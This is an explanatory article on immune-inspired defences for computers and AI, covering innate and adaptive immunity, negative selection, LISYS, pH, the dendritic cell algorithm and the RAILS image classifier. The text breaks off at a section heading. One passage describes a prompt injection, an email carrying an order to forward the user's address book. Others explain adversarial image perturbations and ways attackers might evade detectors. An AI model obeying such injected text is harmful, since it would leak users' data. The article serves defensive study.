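# Immune-system designs for AI: fast built-in defences paired with slower learned ones

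## Fast and slow immunity in the body, and how the idea applies to machines

An immune-system design for AI combines two defences that work at different speeds. One is fast, general and built in before any attack. The other learns slowly from attacks and becomes specific to those attacks. The arrangement comes from vertebrates, whose bodies respond to an infection within minutes with general defences and then, some days later, with cells that match the particular microbe. Researchers first copied it in artificial immune systems that detect intruders on computers. They later used it to defend image classifiers (programs that label pictures), language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply) and AI agents (language models that can act, for instance by sending email or running code).

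Biologists call the fast response innate immunity and the learned one adaptive immunity. In a machine's defences, the innate layer is the fast, built-in part and the adaptive layer is the part that learns.

### The innate response

A microbe has to cross the skin or the linings of the gut and airways, where antimicrobial proteins act as natural antibiotics, before it meets any immune cell. A microbe that gets through meets complement, a group of around 30 blood proteins that coat microbes and help other cells destroy them. It also meets macrophages, cells in almost all tissues that engulf and kill microbes. According to W. W. Norton's *Principles of innate immunity*, part of a standard immunology textbook, these reactions typically start within minutes of infection.

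Innate immune cells detect microbes through receptors whose genes stay the same throughout a person's life. The body has fewer than 100 types of these receptors, so each type has to detect many kinds of microbe. It does this by binding to structures that many microbes share and the body's own cells lack, such as components of bacterial cell walls. These structures have stayed largely unchanged through evolution, which is why a small, fixed set of receptors can work. Other innate receptors respond to signs of damage, such as ATP outside cells, where it is not normally found.

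The same economy limits the innate response. *Principles of innate and adaptive immunity* (Janeway, Travers and Walport, 2001) points out that microbes evolve faster than their hosts, and many harmful bacteria have acquired a capsule that hides the structures the innate response recognises. Viruses carry no unchanging molecules like those of bacteria, and macrophages rarely recognise them directly. Innate mechanisms also leave no long-term protective memory, according to BioNumbers' *Duration of innate immunity response*, so the innate response to a second infection is much the same as to the first.

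### The adaptive response

The adaptive response depends on lymphocytes, white blood cells of two main kinds. B cells can release antibodies, proteins that bind to a particular target, while T cells kill infected cells or regulate other immune cells. Each lymphocyte carries receptors of a single shape, which the cell assembles at random from gene segments as it develops. One person has lymphocytes of at least 100 million different specificities at any time, according to W. W. Norton's *Principles of adaptive immunity*. The body produces this variety before it meets any particular microbes, and infection then selects the cells whose receptors happen to fit them.

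Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed the theory of clonal selection in the 1950s. When a lymphocyte's receptor binds tightly to a foreign molecule, the cell starts to divide. Its descendants inherit the same receptor, so one rare matching cell produces a large population of identical cells, called a clone. Burnet's theory also required the body to remove lymphocytes that react to its own molecules, and to do so early in their development.

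To start the process, T cells normally need both a match and a signal from dendritic cells, which belong to the innate system and take up material from surrounding tissues. When a dendritic cell's fixed receptors bind to a microbe, the cell breaks the microbe into fragments, travels to a nearby lymph node and displays the fragments to the T cells there. Inflammation speeds this up by increasing the flow of lymph, the fluid that carries microbes and their fragments to the node. Janeway and colleagues explain that dendritic cells that have detected no threat instead induce tolerance of the body's own molecules.

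The body's slower, learned immunity depends on its fast, innate defences. Immunologists ran into this in experimental immunisations, where purified proteins often provoked no response until researchers added killed bacteria or bacterial extracts, which set off the innate receptors. Charles Janeway called this requirement the immunologist's "dirty little secret". The innate alarm therefore filters what the slower system learns from, as well as giving it time to respond. A machine defence needs some equivalent filter, because a system that learned from every unusual input would soon learn many spurious patterns.

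The stages overlap, and they differ greatly in speed. The times below come from W. W. Norton.

| Stage | Typical start after infection | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation, complement, engulfing of microbes | Minutes | Days |
| First activation of matching T and B cells | Hours | Days |
| Formation of fighting cells and memory cells, production of antibody | Days | Weeks |
| Elimination of the microbe by those cells and antibodies | A few days | Weeks |
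| Memory | Days to weeks | Can be lifelong |

Other textbooks give slightly different timings. Macmillan's *Mammals have both innate and adaptive defenses* divides the innate response into an early phase (0 to 4 hours) and a middle phase (4 to 96 hours), and Macmillan's corresponding table places the adaptive response after 96 hours. Janeway and colleagues give a delay of 4 to 7 days before the adaptive response takes effect. *Optimal evolutionary decision-making to store immune memory* (Schnaack and Nourmohammad, 2021) gives 1 to 2 weeks for a response to a wholly new microbe. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a response can begin to help well before it is complete.

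According to a Wolters Kluwer textbook, the delay occurs because matching lymphocytes are very rare and are activated away from the site of infection. A rough calculation shows the effect of rarity. About a billion lymphocytes circulate at any one time, which leaves only about ten for each of 100 million specificities. Dividing cells take about half a day to two days to double in number, so a thousandfold increase, which needs ten doublings, takes roughly 5 to 20 days.

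As B cells multiply, their receptor genes also mutate, and the cells that bind the microbe more tightly outcompete the others. Several rounds of this process, called affinity maturation, can raise binding strength up to 10,000-fold. Some of the cells then persist as memory cells. On a later infection, memory B cells start dividing 1 to 2 days sooner than cells new to the microbe, and two to three times as many of them divide. They don't divide noticeably faster, so the benefit of memory is a head start, which Schnaack and Nourmohammad put at 1.5 to 5 days. A vaccine provides that head start without the disease. In a machine defence, immune memory is whatever the adaptive layer keeps from one attack to respond sooner to a similar one. A vaccine is a set of examples or rules that the defence receives before it meets real attacks.

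Because the body assembles receptors at random, some will fit its own tissue. Ray Owen found in the late 1940s that twin calves that had shared a placenta did not react against each other's tissues, which suggested that the body acquires tolerance during development. Experimenters confirmed in the late 1980s that many self-reactive lymphocytes die before they mature. Others survive but are inactive or suppressed by other cells. Autoimmune disease follows when these controls fail. The machine counterpart of an autoimmune reaction is a false positive, in which the defence treats a harmless input or action as an attack.

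### Why two speeds can pay

The innate response detects only a few microbial structures, so on its own it would miss any microbe that hides them. The adaptive response takes most of a week to act against a new microbe, which can multiply in the meantime, and it normally needs a signal from the innate response to start. Together they protect against a wider range of microbes, but both can damage the body's own tissue, and immune memory causes further problems.

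Schnaack and Nourmohammad modelled one such difficulty mathematically. A receptor that binds very tightly to one microbe tends to bind poorly to altered versions of it. In the model, binding strength is proportional to α·exp[−(αd)^θ], where d is the distance between the microbe the receptor adapted to and the one now present, α is the receptor's specificity and θ sets the shape of the curve. With θ = 2, a specific receptor (α = 4) binds the original microbe (d = 0) twice as strongly as a broader one (α = 2). At d = 0.5, the specific receptor's strength is about 0.07, while the broader receptor's is about 0.74, roughly ten times as much.

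In the model, the kind of memory that served an organism best over many infections depended on how far the microbe changed between infections, measured against the range of a highly specific receptor. The comparison counted both the quality of the match and the time lost before a new response began. When the change was below about 20 per cent of that range, highly specific memory was best. Between roughly 20 and 60 per cent, broader and weaker memory did better, because a mediocre response can be more useful than an excellent one that comes later. Beyond 60 per cent, memory was of little use, and it was best to start a new response each time. When the model contained microbes that changed at many different rates, the best strategy was to keep both specific and broad memory.

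Old immune memory can also do harm. A memory response that only partly matches an infection may suppress the new response needed to fight it, an effect immunologists call original antigenic sin. Schnaack and Nourmohammad cite the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, when some people exposed to related strains in childhood produced antibodies against a narrow set of sites on the virus. By 2013–2014 the virus had mutated at those sites, and middle-aged people with that earlier memory suffered disproportionately.

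Stromberg and Carlson (2006), in *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence*, modelled a different drawback of immune memory. In their simulation, memory cut the severity of an infection, measured as the total amount of microbe present over its course, from 8,860 on a first infection to 1,525 on an identical second one. But they also held the total number of resting lymphocytes constant, so every memory cell displaced a cell that might have matched something new. Over a simulated lifetime, expected severity fell until about 250 infections and then rose, because few uncommitted cells were left to respond to rare infections. Machines have ample storage for old attacks, so this result applies to them only where a comparable resource is limited, as the size of a classifier or the time it may spend on each input often is.

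The remaining trade-off is between catching threats and avoiding false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that a defence catches, and specificity, in its second, statistical sense, is the share of harmless signals that it leaves alone. In *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history*, Downie, Mayer and colleagues (2021) describe the immune system as a detector with a threshold. Signals from microbes and from the body's own tissue overlap, so a lower threshold catches more infections but causes more damage to healthy tissue, while a higher one does the reverse. Plotting the results for every possible threshold gives a receiver-operator curve. Changing the threshold only moves the defence along this curve. Improving the curve itself requires signals that overlap less or a detector that can pick up finer differences.

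The best point on the curve depends on the surroundings. Earlier work that Downie and colleagues build on found that a higher risk of infection generally favours sensitivity. In their own model, the same pattern of reproduction favoured the most specific defence when infection risk fell at maturity and the least specific one when it rose.

False positives are especially troublesome for machines because attacks are rare. Suppose a filter reads 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attacks, and that it stops 95 per cent of attacks but also wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless messages. Each day it will stop 95 attacks and 999 harmless messages. Any filter that looks for something rare has the same problem.

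### Random and adversarial noise

Engineers have long built systems that tolerate random disturbance, such as grain in a photograph or static on a telephone line. But with adversarial noise, an opponent chooses the disturbance to cause an error.

A classifier that decides whether a photograph shows a dog might take in 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each). In a simplified version, it multiplies each number by a weight, positive or negative but always of the same size, and adds up the results. If every number is shifted up or down at random by the same amount, too small to see, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by about 388 times the effect of a single shift (388 is roughly the square root of 150,528). An attacker who knows the weights can choose the directions so that all the effects add up, moving the total by 150,528 times the effect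 of a single shift. The attacker's changes may look as faint to a person as the random ones, but they move the score about 388 times as far. Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but over very small changes many of them behave enough like one for the attack to work.

Suppose a user asks a language model to summarise an email. Typing errors and a few garbled characters will rarely do more than make the summary slightly worse. A cleanly written email is far more dangerous if it includes a sentence that reads like an order from the user, such as one telling the model to forward the user's address book to a stranger. Researchers call this kind of attack a prompt injection.

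A good record against random noise is therefore weak evidence of how a defence will fare against an opponent. Microbes fall between the two. Their mutations are random, but the variants that escape the immune system are the ones that multiply, so over time the body faces something that resembles a deliberate search for its weak points. Human attackers can shorten the search by studying the defence and designing an attack around it. The research literature usually calls this an adaptive attack, although it has nothing to do with the adaptive layer.

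### The exposure window

In a machine defence, the response delay is the time from the first successful attack to a working learned response. It includes the time people or programs need to notice the attack, learn from it, check the result and deploy it. The exposure window is the part of that delay when only the innate layer defends against the new attack. In the simplest case, it lasts for the whole delay.

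A short sum shows what the window costs. Let attackers make L attempts an hour over a period of T hours, counted from the first success. Let p be the attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, before the learned response arrives, and let q be the rate afterwards. If the response arrives after D hours, the expected number of successful attacks is

L[pD + q(T − D)].

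In an example with invented numbers, attackers make 100 attempts an hour for 30 days (720 hours). The response takes effect after 48 hours and cuts the success rate from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent. About 374 attacks succeed, 240 of them in the first 48 hours, which make up less than 7 per cent of the period. The table varies one quantity at a time.

| Case | During the window | Afterwards | Total |
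|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 240 | 134 | 374 |
| Delay halved (D = 24) | 120 | 139 | 259 |
| Early success rate halved (p = 0.025) | 120 | 134 | 254 |
| Later success rate halved (q = 0.001) | 240 | 67 | 307 |
| Much weaker innate layer (p = 0.5) | 2,400 | 134 | 2,534 |
| No adaptive layer | 3,600 | – | 3,600 |

Learning twice as fast helps almost as much as building an innate layer that lets through half as many attacks. Halving D stops L(p − q)D/2 attacks, about 115, and halving p stops LpD/2, which is 120. These figures stay close as long as q is small compared with p. Making the learned response twice as good helps less, because most of the damage happens before it arrives. The last two rows show why both layers matter, since a serious weakness in either one multiplies the total several times.

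All of this rests on the strong assumption that attackers do not change their behaviour. They will probably repeat what works, much as a microbe multiplies while the body prepares its response. Suppose that attempts start at 100 an hour and double every 12 hours until the response arrives. Attackers then succeed about 1,300 times in the 48-hour window instead of 240. Halving the early success rate reduces that number to about 650, but halving the delay reduces it to about 260, so a faster response helps much more. Attackers may also alter the attack once the learned response is in place, in which case q climbs back towards p and a new exposure window opens. The calculation also leaves out harm from the response itself, such as false positives or the oscillation that can follow when a defence acts on old information.

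## Early computer immune systems for detecting intruders

Most virus scanners of the early 1990s searched files for signatures, patterns taken from viruses that analysts had already studied. A new virus got past them until someone had caught it, extracted a signature and sent out an update. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) proposed a detector that needs only a clean copy of the data it protects, not examples of attacks. In *Learning from the Immune System*, Somayaji describes their work as the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. Over the next decade, Stephanie Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico extended the idea from files to networks and running programs.

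### Negative selection

Immunologists call the early removal of self-reactive T cells negative selection. Forrest and colleagues did the same with strings of bits:

1. Cut the data to be protected, such as a program file, into segments of equal length. These are the normal strings.
2. Generate random strings of the same length.
3. Delete every random string that matches a normal string, and keep the rest as detectors.
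4. Compare the protected data with the detectors at regular intervals. No detector matched the data at the start, so any match means that the data have changed.

Exact matches between long strings are very rare, so the method counts two strings as matching if they agree in at least r adjacent positions.

For example, the 16-bit file 1011011100110000 can be cut into four normal strings: 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. If r is 2, two strings match when they agree in at least two adjacent positions. The program deletes the random strings 1000 and 1100 because they agree with 0000 in the last three and last two positions, respectively. It keeps 1101 as a detector because that string never agrees with a normal string in two adjacent positions. If a virus then changes 0000 to 0100, the new string agrees with the detector in the second and third positions and sets off the alarm. If the virus instead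 changes 0000 to 0010, the new string doesn't agree with the detector in any position, and the change goes unnoticed.

More detectors would not help here, because 1101 is the only one of the sixteen possible four-bit strings that survives deletion. It catches eight of the twelve abnormal strings, and no valid detector exists for the other four (0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010). Researchers call such strings holes. D’haeseleer proved in *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection Theory* that holes exist for a large class of matching rules.

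The method's other weakness is cost. In most of their experiments Forrest and colleagues used 32-bit strings and r = 8, which gives two random strings a probability P_M of about 0.0502 of matching. If the defender accepts a probability P_f of 0.1 of missing a random change to one string, 46 detectors are enough, however much data there is to protect. The difficulty lies in finding those 46. A random candidate survives only if it fails to match every one of the N_S normal strings, which happens with probability (1 − P_M)^N_S. The expected number of candidates is therefore

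N_R0 = −ln(P_f) / [P_M (1 − P_M)^N_S].

| Normal strings | Data protected | Candidates that survive | Candidates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 bytes | 1 in 173 | About 7,900 |
| 200 | 800 bytes | 1 in 29,800 | About 1.37 million |
| 1,000 | 4,000 bytes | 1 in 2 × 10²² | About 10²⁴ |

Doubling the data from 100 strings to 200 multiplies the work by 173. Forrest and colleagues pointed out that the defender can avoid such a steep increase by tightening the matching rule as the data grow, so that P_M stays close to 1/N_S. For 200 strings, this would cut the number of candidate detectors to about 1,250. But each detector would then match fewer strings, so the defender would need about 460 detectors instead of 46, and every file size would need its own matching rule.

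Real programs were much easier to protect than random data. Forrest and colleagues infected a DOS program of 655 strings with a simple virus. With r = 9, ten detectors caught the infection in all 100 trials, and finding them took an average of 7,274 candidates. The formula would give roughly 100 million candidates for random data of the same size. Program code is repetitive, which leaves more possible detectors, and the virus altered about 76 strings, any of which could reveal it. In a harder test, with a single random change to a set of 128 random strings, 46 detectors caught 84.3 per cent of changes, below the predicted 90.6 per cent.

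Each computer generates its own random detectors, so one machine may catch an attack that another misses. If each machine misses a change one time in ten, and their detectors are independent, five machines will all miss it once in 100,000 times. A signature scanner doesn't provide this protection, because every copy misses the same attacks.

The method only suits data that rarely change, and it doesn't detect deletions. Forrest and colleagues also described an attack designed to evade the defence, in which a virus assembles itself entirely from segments of the file it infects. They thought this would be very hard in practice and suggested giving each machine a different segment length, but they reported no tests of the attack or the remedy. The detectors also didn't learn from attacks they caught. Although the method copied part of adaptive immunity, it worked like an innate layer because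 it was fixed in advance and general in what it detected.

### A network defence with memory

In *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997) set out a broader programme that included several layers of defence, automated response and tolerance of imperfect detection. Hofmeyr and Forrest then built LISYS, a network intrusion detector with a form of immune memory, which they described in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*.

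LISYS monitors connections between computers. It encodes each connection's two addresses and type of service as a 49-bit string, and it treats connections that occur often as normal. Each computer on the network holds 100 detectors. A new detector starts as a random string and is deleted if it matches any connection in its first four days. After that, it raises an alarm only once it has accumulated ten matches, and its match count gradually falls when no new matches occur.

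A human operator then has a day to confirm the alarm. If the operator does nothing, LISYS treats it as a false positive and deletes the detector. If the operator confirms the attack, the best-matching detectors become memory detectors, which last indefinitely and need only one match to respond. Ordinary detectors last 14 days on average, so the gaps in coverage keep moving.

Hofmeyr and Forrest tested LISYS in simulation with data from 50 computers in their own department. The normal data came from 50 days of traffic, which they reduced to 1.5 million connections and 3,900 distinct strings. The attack data came from logs of seven real incidents, most of them probes for weak points. LISYS detected all seven and averaged 1.76 false positives a day, on a network with about 25,000 new connections daily.

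When Hofmeyr and Forrest cut the detectors' probation period from four days to half a day, false positives rose from 1.7 to 15 a day. Longer probation also has drawbacks, because detectors on probation don't protect anything, and an attack already under way may eliminate the detectors that would have caught it. The operator's confirmation reduced false positives by a factor of three.

The researchers tested LISYS's memory with 1,000 random connections between internal computers, which resemble normal traffic and are hard to detect. LISYS caught 25 per cent of them the first time and 75 per cent when they repeated the same set 20 days later. This is good evidence that memory helps against an exact repeat, but it doesn't show how well memory would work if the attacker had changed the attack in the meantime.

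The false-alarm rate was low partly because Hofmeyr and Forrest excluded traffic to web and file servers, which constantly deal with new computers and so have no stable pattern of normal connections. The system would therefore miss attacks through those services. It might also miss an attacker who made fewer than ten suspicious connections, or who spaced them far enough apart that earlier matches no longer counted. Hofmeyr and Forrest acknowledged both problems. In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman later tested a simplified version of the system on more controlled data and examined which settings did most to limit false alarms.

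### Slowing suspicious programs

LISYS only raised alarms. An automatic response can come far sooner than a human one, but a mistaken one can cut off a legitimate user. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) tried a milder response. Their addition to the Linux operating system, pH (for "process homeostasis"), slowed down any program that began to behave unusually.

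pH monitors system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, had found that short sequences of these calls distinguish normal from abnormal behaviour in several common Unix programs. For each program, pH records which calls have come shortly before which others, and at what distance. Suppose that in training the call "open" has directly followed only "brk" and "close". If it now directly follows "mmap", pH counts an anomaly.

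Intrusions tend to produce a few anomalies close together in an otherwise normal sequence. pH therefore counts the anomalies among a program's last 128 calls and delays each new call by an amount proportional to 2ⁿ, where n is that count. At the setting Somayaji and Forrest used in their tests, the delay per call is 0.08 seconds for one recent anomaly, 0.64 seconds for four, about 10 seconds for eight, and nearly three minutes for twelve. Since a program may make hundreds of calls to do anything useful, the larger delays effectively stop it.

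Somayaji and Forrest argued that no detector of unusual behaviour will ever be free of false positives. Users keep doing new things, software changes, and the same action can be legitimate for an administrator and an intrusion for anyone else. If a defence kills programs, every false positive shuts down a legitimate one. Slowing a program does little harm when the evidence is weak, becomes severe only as evidence accumulates, and stops by itself if the program returns to normal. The delay also leaves time for a slower, more careful analysis and reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make during the exposure window, before a better response is ready. Later throttles on network worms rely on similar reasoning.

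pH was tested against three attacks that gave an intruder full control of the machine. The tests also covered a stricter response, which stopped a suspicious program from starting any other program.

| Attack | Anomalies | Delays alone | Blocking new programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden password in a remote-login program | 5 | Intruder logged in, but the connection was very slow | Stopped the attack |
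| Memory overflow in the same program | 4 | Intruder gained control, but with slowed commands | Stopped the attack |
| Flaw in the Linux kernel, reached through a mail program | 47 in one process | Delays of at least two hours | No effect |

Delays alone reliably stopped only the attack that produced many anomalies. Each of the two responses helped where the other fell short, though three attacks are too few to show how often that would happen. Monitoring every program slowed a large compilation job by about 4 per cent, and a user with the delays switched off would hardly have noticed the monitoring.

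With its delays switched on, pH also slowed legitimate programs. It quickly built normal profiles for small programs that ran all the time, such as a desktop clock and a battery monitor, because they made the same calls over and over. When the user moved a window or changed desktops, these programs behaved differently and pH slowed them down. These were minor nuisances, but pH also delayed the X server, the program that controls the screen, which could freeze the user's whole session or leave the video hardware in a bad state. Somayaji and Forrest found that they could avoid most of these problems by starting and stopping the X server a few times, so that pH learned those sequences too.

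Large programs had the opposite problem. The Netscape browser and the Emacs text editor behaved in so many different ways that pH never settled on a normal profile for them, so it neither slowed nor protected them.

pH could adjust to new behaviour by accepting it as normal after a certain number of anomalies. A low limit kept false positives down, but it also made it easier for pH to learn an attack as normal. Somayaji and Forrest recommended a limit below 10 while the system was settling in and at least 20 afterwards. They warned as well that an attacker could read the stored profiles to design a less visible attack, or deliberately provoke harmless anomalies in someone else's program so that pH would slow it to a halt. Their experiments covered neither case.

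### Danger theory and the dendritic cell algorithm

LISYS and pH both flag unusual activity, but much of the unusual activity on a computer is harmless. The body faces the same problem, because food and some bacteria are foreign but harmless. In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed what became known as danger theory, which holds that the immune system responds mainly to signs of damage and much less to foreignness. Computer scientists could use the theory to reduce false positives by requiring evidence of harm before a system responds.

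In LISYS, a human operator confirmed alarms and so played the role of the second signal that T cells need. Hofmeyr and Forrest hoped to replace the operator with an automatic indicator of damage, and suggested using a separate intrusion detector on each computer or measurements of falling performance.

In the 2000s, Julie Greensmith, Uwe Aickelin and others turned this idea into a working innate layer, the dendritic cell algorithm. It takes in one stream of possible causes of an attack, such as running programs, and another of signals about the state of the machine. The designer sorts the signals in advance into signs of danger, such as a burst of network errors, and signs of safety, such as a steady flow of traffic.

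A population of artificial cells samples both streams. Each cell collects items and adds up the signals it receives until it reaches a limit, which differs from cell to cell. It then labels everything it has collected as dangerous or normal, depending on which kind of signal prevailed. A program's score is the share of its labels that are "dangerous". If ten cells collect a program scanning the network and eight label it dangerous, it scores 0.8.

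The algorithm needs no training on attacks, so it can start work at once, as an innate layer should. But it relies on correlation in time, so it will wrongly implicate a harmless program that runs throughout an attack. The cells have different limits and therefore sample over different lengths of time, which reduces this error but does not eliminate it. The result also depends on which signals the designer chooses. The algorithm will not detect an attacker who can steal data without causing any of the listed signs of danger.

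### Designs with two explicit layers

Elhaj (2020) points out in *A Multi-Layer Network Defense System Based on Artificial Immune System* that most early artificial immune systems copied only adaptive immunity. His doctoral project at Sudan University of Science and Technology adds an innate layer, a fuzzy expert system made of if-then rules whose terms apply by degrees. For example, a connection might count as 0.7 "long" and 0.3 "medium", and the program combines such values to classify it. The adaptive layer handles traffic that the rules leave unresolved, using 256-bit detectors and combining negative selection with two other immune algorithms.

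Elhaj tested the system on KDD'99, a collection of labelled network connections from a 1999 competition, and on its revised version, NSL-KDD. The innate layer dealt with about 80 per cent of the traffic. It detected about 97.8 per cent of attacks and had a false positive rate of 1.7 per cent, which would still mean several hundred false alarms a day on a network with 25,000 daily connections. The adaptive layer had a false positive rate of 0.78 per cent after a confirmation step like the one in LISYS.

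Elhaj justifies the fuzzy layer partly by its speed, but the thesis abstract gives no response times. It does report a lighter workload for the slower layer, which has to examine only a fifth of the traffic. Because the two layers process the same traffic one after the other, the detection scores don't measure how well the innate layer would cover an exposure window.

*HAIS-IDS* (Soni, Bhatt and Yadav, 2024) presents a two-layer system for connected devices with little computing power, such as household sensors. Its innate layer is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each traffic record into a short code and then reconstructs it. The layer varies the code to generate altered copies of suspicious records, imitating clonal selection. The adaptive layer is another neural network, loosely modelled on dendritic cells. It combines these copies with examples of normal traffic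 and scores new traffic. The system sends traffic that scores above a threshold to a central management facility as suspicious, and stores the rest to update the adaptive layer's examples.

Soni and colleagues tested the system on six public datasets and then repeated the tests with each layer removed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Both layers | Without innate layer | Without adaptive layer |
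|---|---|---|---|
| MQTTset | 99.83 | 95.78 | 99.35 |
| UFPI-NCAD-IoT | 95.92 | 91.64 | 92.44 |
| MQTT-IoT-IDS2020 | 92.11 | 90.54 | 91.84 |
| Bot-IoT | 89.06 | 84.91 | 82.44 |
| KDD'99 | 87.64 | 82.12 | 87.02 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.12 | 71.45 | 72.54 |

Both layers helped on all six datasets, but on three of them, removing the adaptive layer lowered performance by less than one percentage point. This may be because the datasets are fixed recordings in which no attacker changes tactics, so the layer has little to adapt to.

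The system's lead over ordinary methods was also small in places. On Bot-IoT it scored 89.06 per cent, against 89.00 for TabNet, a standard neural network for tables of data. On KDD'99 it had the highest accuracy, but naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did better on a measure that gives every type of attack equal weight. One row of results for a rival method appears twice, under different measures and partly for a different dataset. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it is a reason for some caution about the comparisons.

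Soni and colleagues did not report response times. They left developing a faster innate layer, which could flag an intrusion in constant time, for future work. Their existing innate layer is a neural network that learns from labelled data, so the names of the two layers reflect their order more than their speed.

### Criticism, replies and what became of the approach

The strongest attack on negative selection came partly from inside the field, as Jonathan Timmis, one of the three researchers behind it, had co-written a textbook on artificial immune systems. In *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space*, Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005) examined the version that uses strings of bits. They concluded that researchers had copied the biological principle too naively and that the method was not suitable for detecting network intrusions.

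Stibor and colleagues noted that researchers had by then developed another version of negative selection to avoid the scaling problem. It represents each connection as a list of numbers, treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. Its detectors are spheres placed where no normal points lie. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005) tested this version on the KDD data in *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques* and found that its detection rate was not competitive with that of statistical methods.

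Geometry probably explains part of this result. The largest sphere that fits inside a cube fills 52 per cent of it in three dimensions but only 0.25 per cent in ten, and the KDD data have about 40 dimensions. Covering the abnormal part of such a space therefore takes an enormous number of spheres. A statistical method can avoid this problem by modelling the normal data, which usually occupy a small region, instead of everything outside it.

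Negative selection had appealed mainly because it could learn from normal data alone and so catch attacks that nobody had seen. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005) challenged this advantage as well in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*. In their tests, the version with spheres needed examples of both normal and abnormal data to reach high accuracy, while a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that draws a boundary around a set of examples, needed only one kind. Stibor (2006) developed the criticism into a doctoral dissertation, *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*.

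Defenders of the approach had some answers. Forrest and colleagues had pointed out in 1994 that the defender has to generate detectors only once, and that checking with them takes little computation. They added that the computation needed to generate detectors makes it hard for an attacker to alter a file and then forge detectors to match. Their experiment with a real program had needed far fewer candidate detectors than the formula predicted. In 2011 Elberfeld and Textor published string-based versions that train efficiently and classify an input in time proportional to its length. This largely answers the complaint about the computation needed to generate detectors one by one, but not the complaint about accuracy, because applying the same detectors more efficiently doesn't close the holes in their coverage.

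The criticism by Stibor and colleagues also doesn't undermine the advantage of giving every machine different detectors, since they compared how well single detection methods classify data. But a defender can vary other methods from machine to machine too, for instance by training each machine's detector on different features of the traffic, so diversity is a weaker reason to prefer negative selection than to avoid identical defences.

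Research on artificial immune systems continued, but the original algorithm, negative selection, lost much of its importance. Elhaj kept it as one of three algorithms in his slower layer and used hand-built rules to handle most of the traffic. Soni and colleagues used neural networks trained by standard methods instead of random detectors. The idea of learning a system's normal behaviour and looking for departures from it has lasted better, mostly among statisticians and machine-learning researchers who don't refer to immunity.

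## RAILS and other image classifiers that adapt to each input

An image classifier under attack has a harder task than an intrusion detector, which only has to raise an alarm when something looks wrong. The classifier has to find the right label for a picture that someone has altered to produce a wrong one. The Robust Adversarial Immune-inspired Learning System (RAILS), developed at the University of Michigan to address this problem, imitates the way B cells multiply and mutate until some of them fit a microbe closely. For each picture it receives, RAILS breeds a population of artificial pictures, and the closest matches vote on the label.

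Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced the system in a preprint, *RAILS* (2020). Their later workshop paper, *Immuno-mimetic Deep Neural Networks (Immuno-Net)* (2021), covers the same system without its memory. The longer journal version of the preprint, *RAILS* (2021), gives the fullest account.

### One image through RAILS

RAILS works on top of a trained neural network. The network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called features. An earlier defence, deep k-nearest neighbours, uses these features to label the image. At each layer, it finds the k training images whose features are closest to those of the input, then counts their labels across all layers. This helps against weak attacks, but a strong attack can push an image's features so far towards a wrong class that most of its neighbours belong to that class.

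Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a bird so that the network labels it "aeroplane", and that there are ten possible labels. RAILS handles it as follows:

1. It searches each class separately and takes, for example, the ten nearest birds, the ten nearest aeroplanes, the ten nearest cats and so on. However far the attacker has moved the image, the birds get the same number of places as the aeroplanes.
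2. It copies each of these neighbours ten times with small random changes, which gives 100 candidates per class and 1,000 in all.
3. It picks parents from these candidates, favouring those that resemble the input. The two parents of a new candidate always come from the same class. The new candidate takes each pixel from one parent or the other, undergoes further small random changes and inherits the parents' label.
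4. It repeats this for several generations. Wang and colleagues used up to ten for colour photographs and up to 50 for handwritten digits.
5. It takes the 5 per cent of the final population that best match the input, here 50 candidates, and gives the image the label that most of them have. These are the "plasma data", named after the plasma cells that release antibodies.

The measure of resemblance is called affinity, as in immunology. If f(x) stands for the features of image x at some layer, the affinity between two images is

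A(x₁, x₂) = −‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖,

the distance between their features with a minus sign, so that a perfect match scores zero. A candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to exp(A/τ), where the "temperature" τ controls how strongly RAILS favours close matches. With τ = 1, a candidate at distance 2 from the input is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one at distance 3. With τ = 10, it is only 1.1 times as likely. Wang and colleagues set τ so that no single class would fill the top 5 per cent at the start, because an early lead for the aeroplanes could otherwise decide the vote.

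The method relies on the hypothesis that a close match is still easier to breed from real birds than from real aeroplanes, because the attacker has changed the bird photograph only slightly. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in individual images, where the true class made up a growing share of the best matches over the generations.

The breeding seems to account for only part of the benefit. When Wang and colleagues switched it off in a test on 2,000 images, accuracy under attack fell from 59.2 to 55.65 per cent. Much of the remaining protection may come from the first step, the separate search in each class, which has no close counterpart in immunology.

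The Michigan group also compared RAILS with real immune cells. They immunised mice with one protein, exposed their B cells in a dish to the same protein or a different one, and used fluorescence to estimate how well the cells matched the protein in the dish. In both the cells and RAILS, affinity rose, dipped and rose again when the starting population suited the target, and the response did not converge otherwise. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that RAILS faithfully imitates the immune system. But the biological curve is a smooth line drawn through five measurements over ten days, and many search procedures improve unevenly. Even a closer likeness to B cells would not make RAILS harder to attack.

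### Static and adaptive learning

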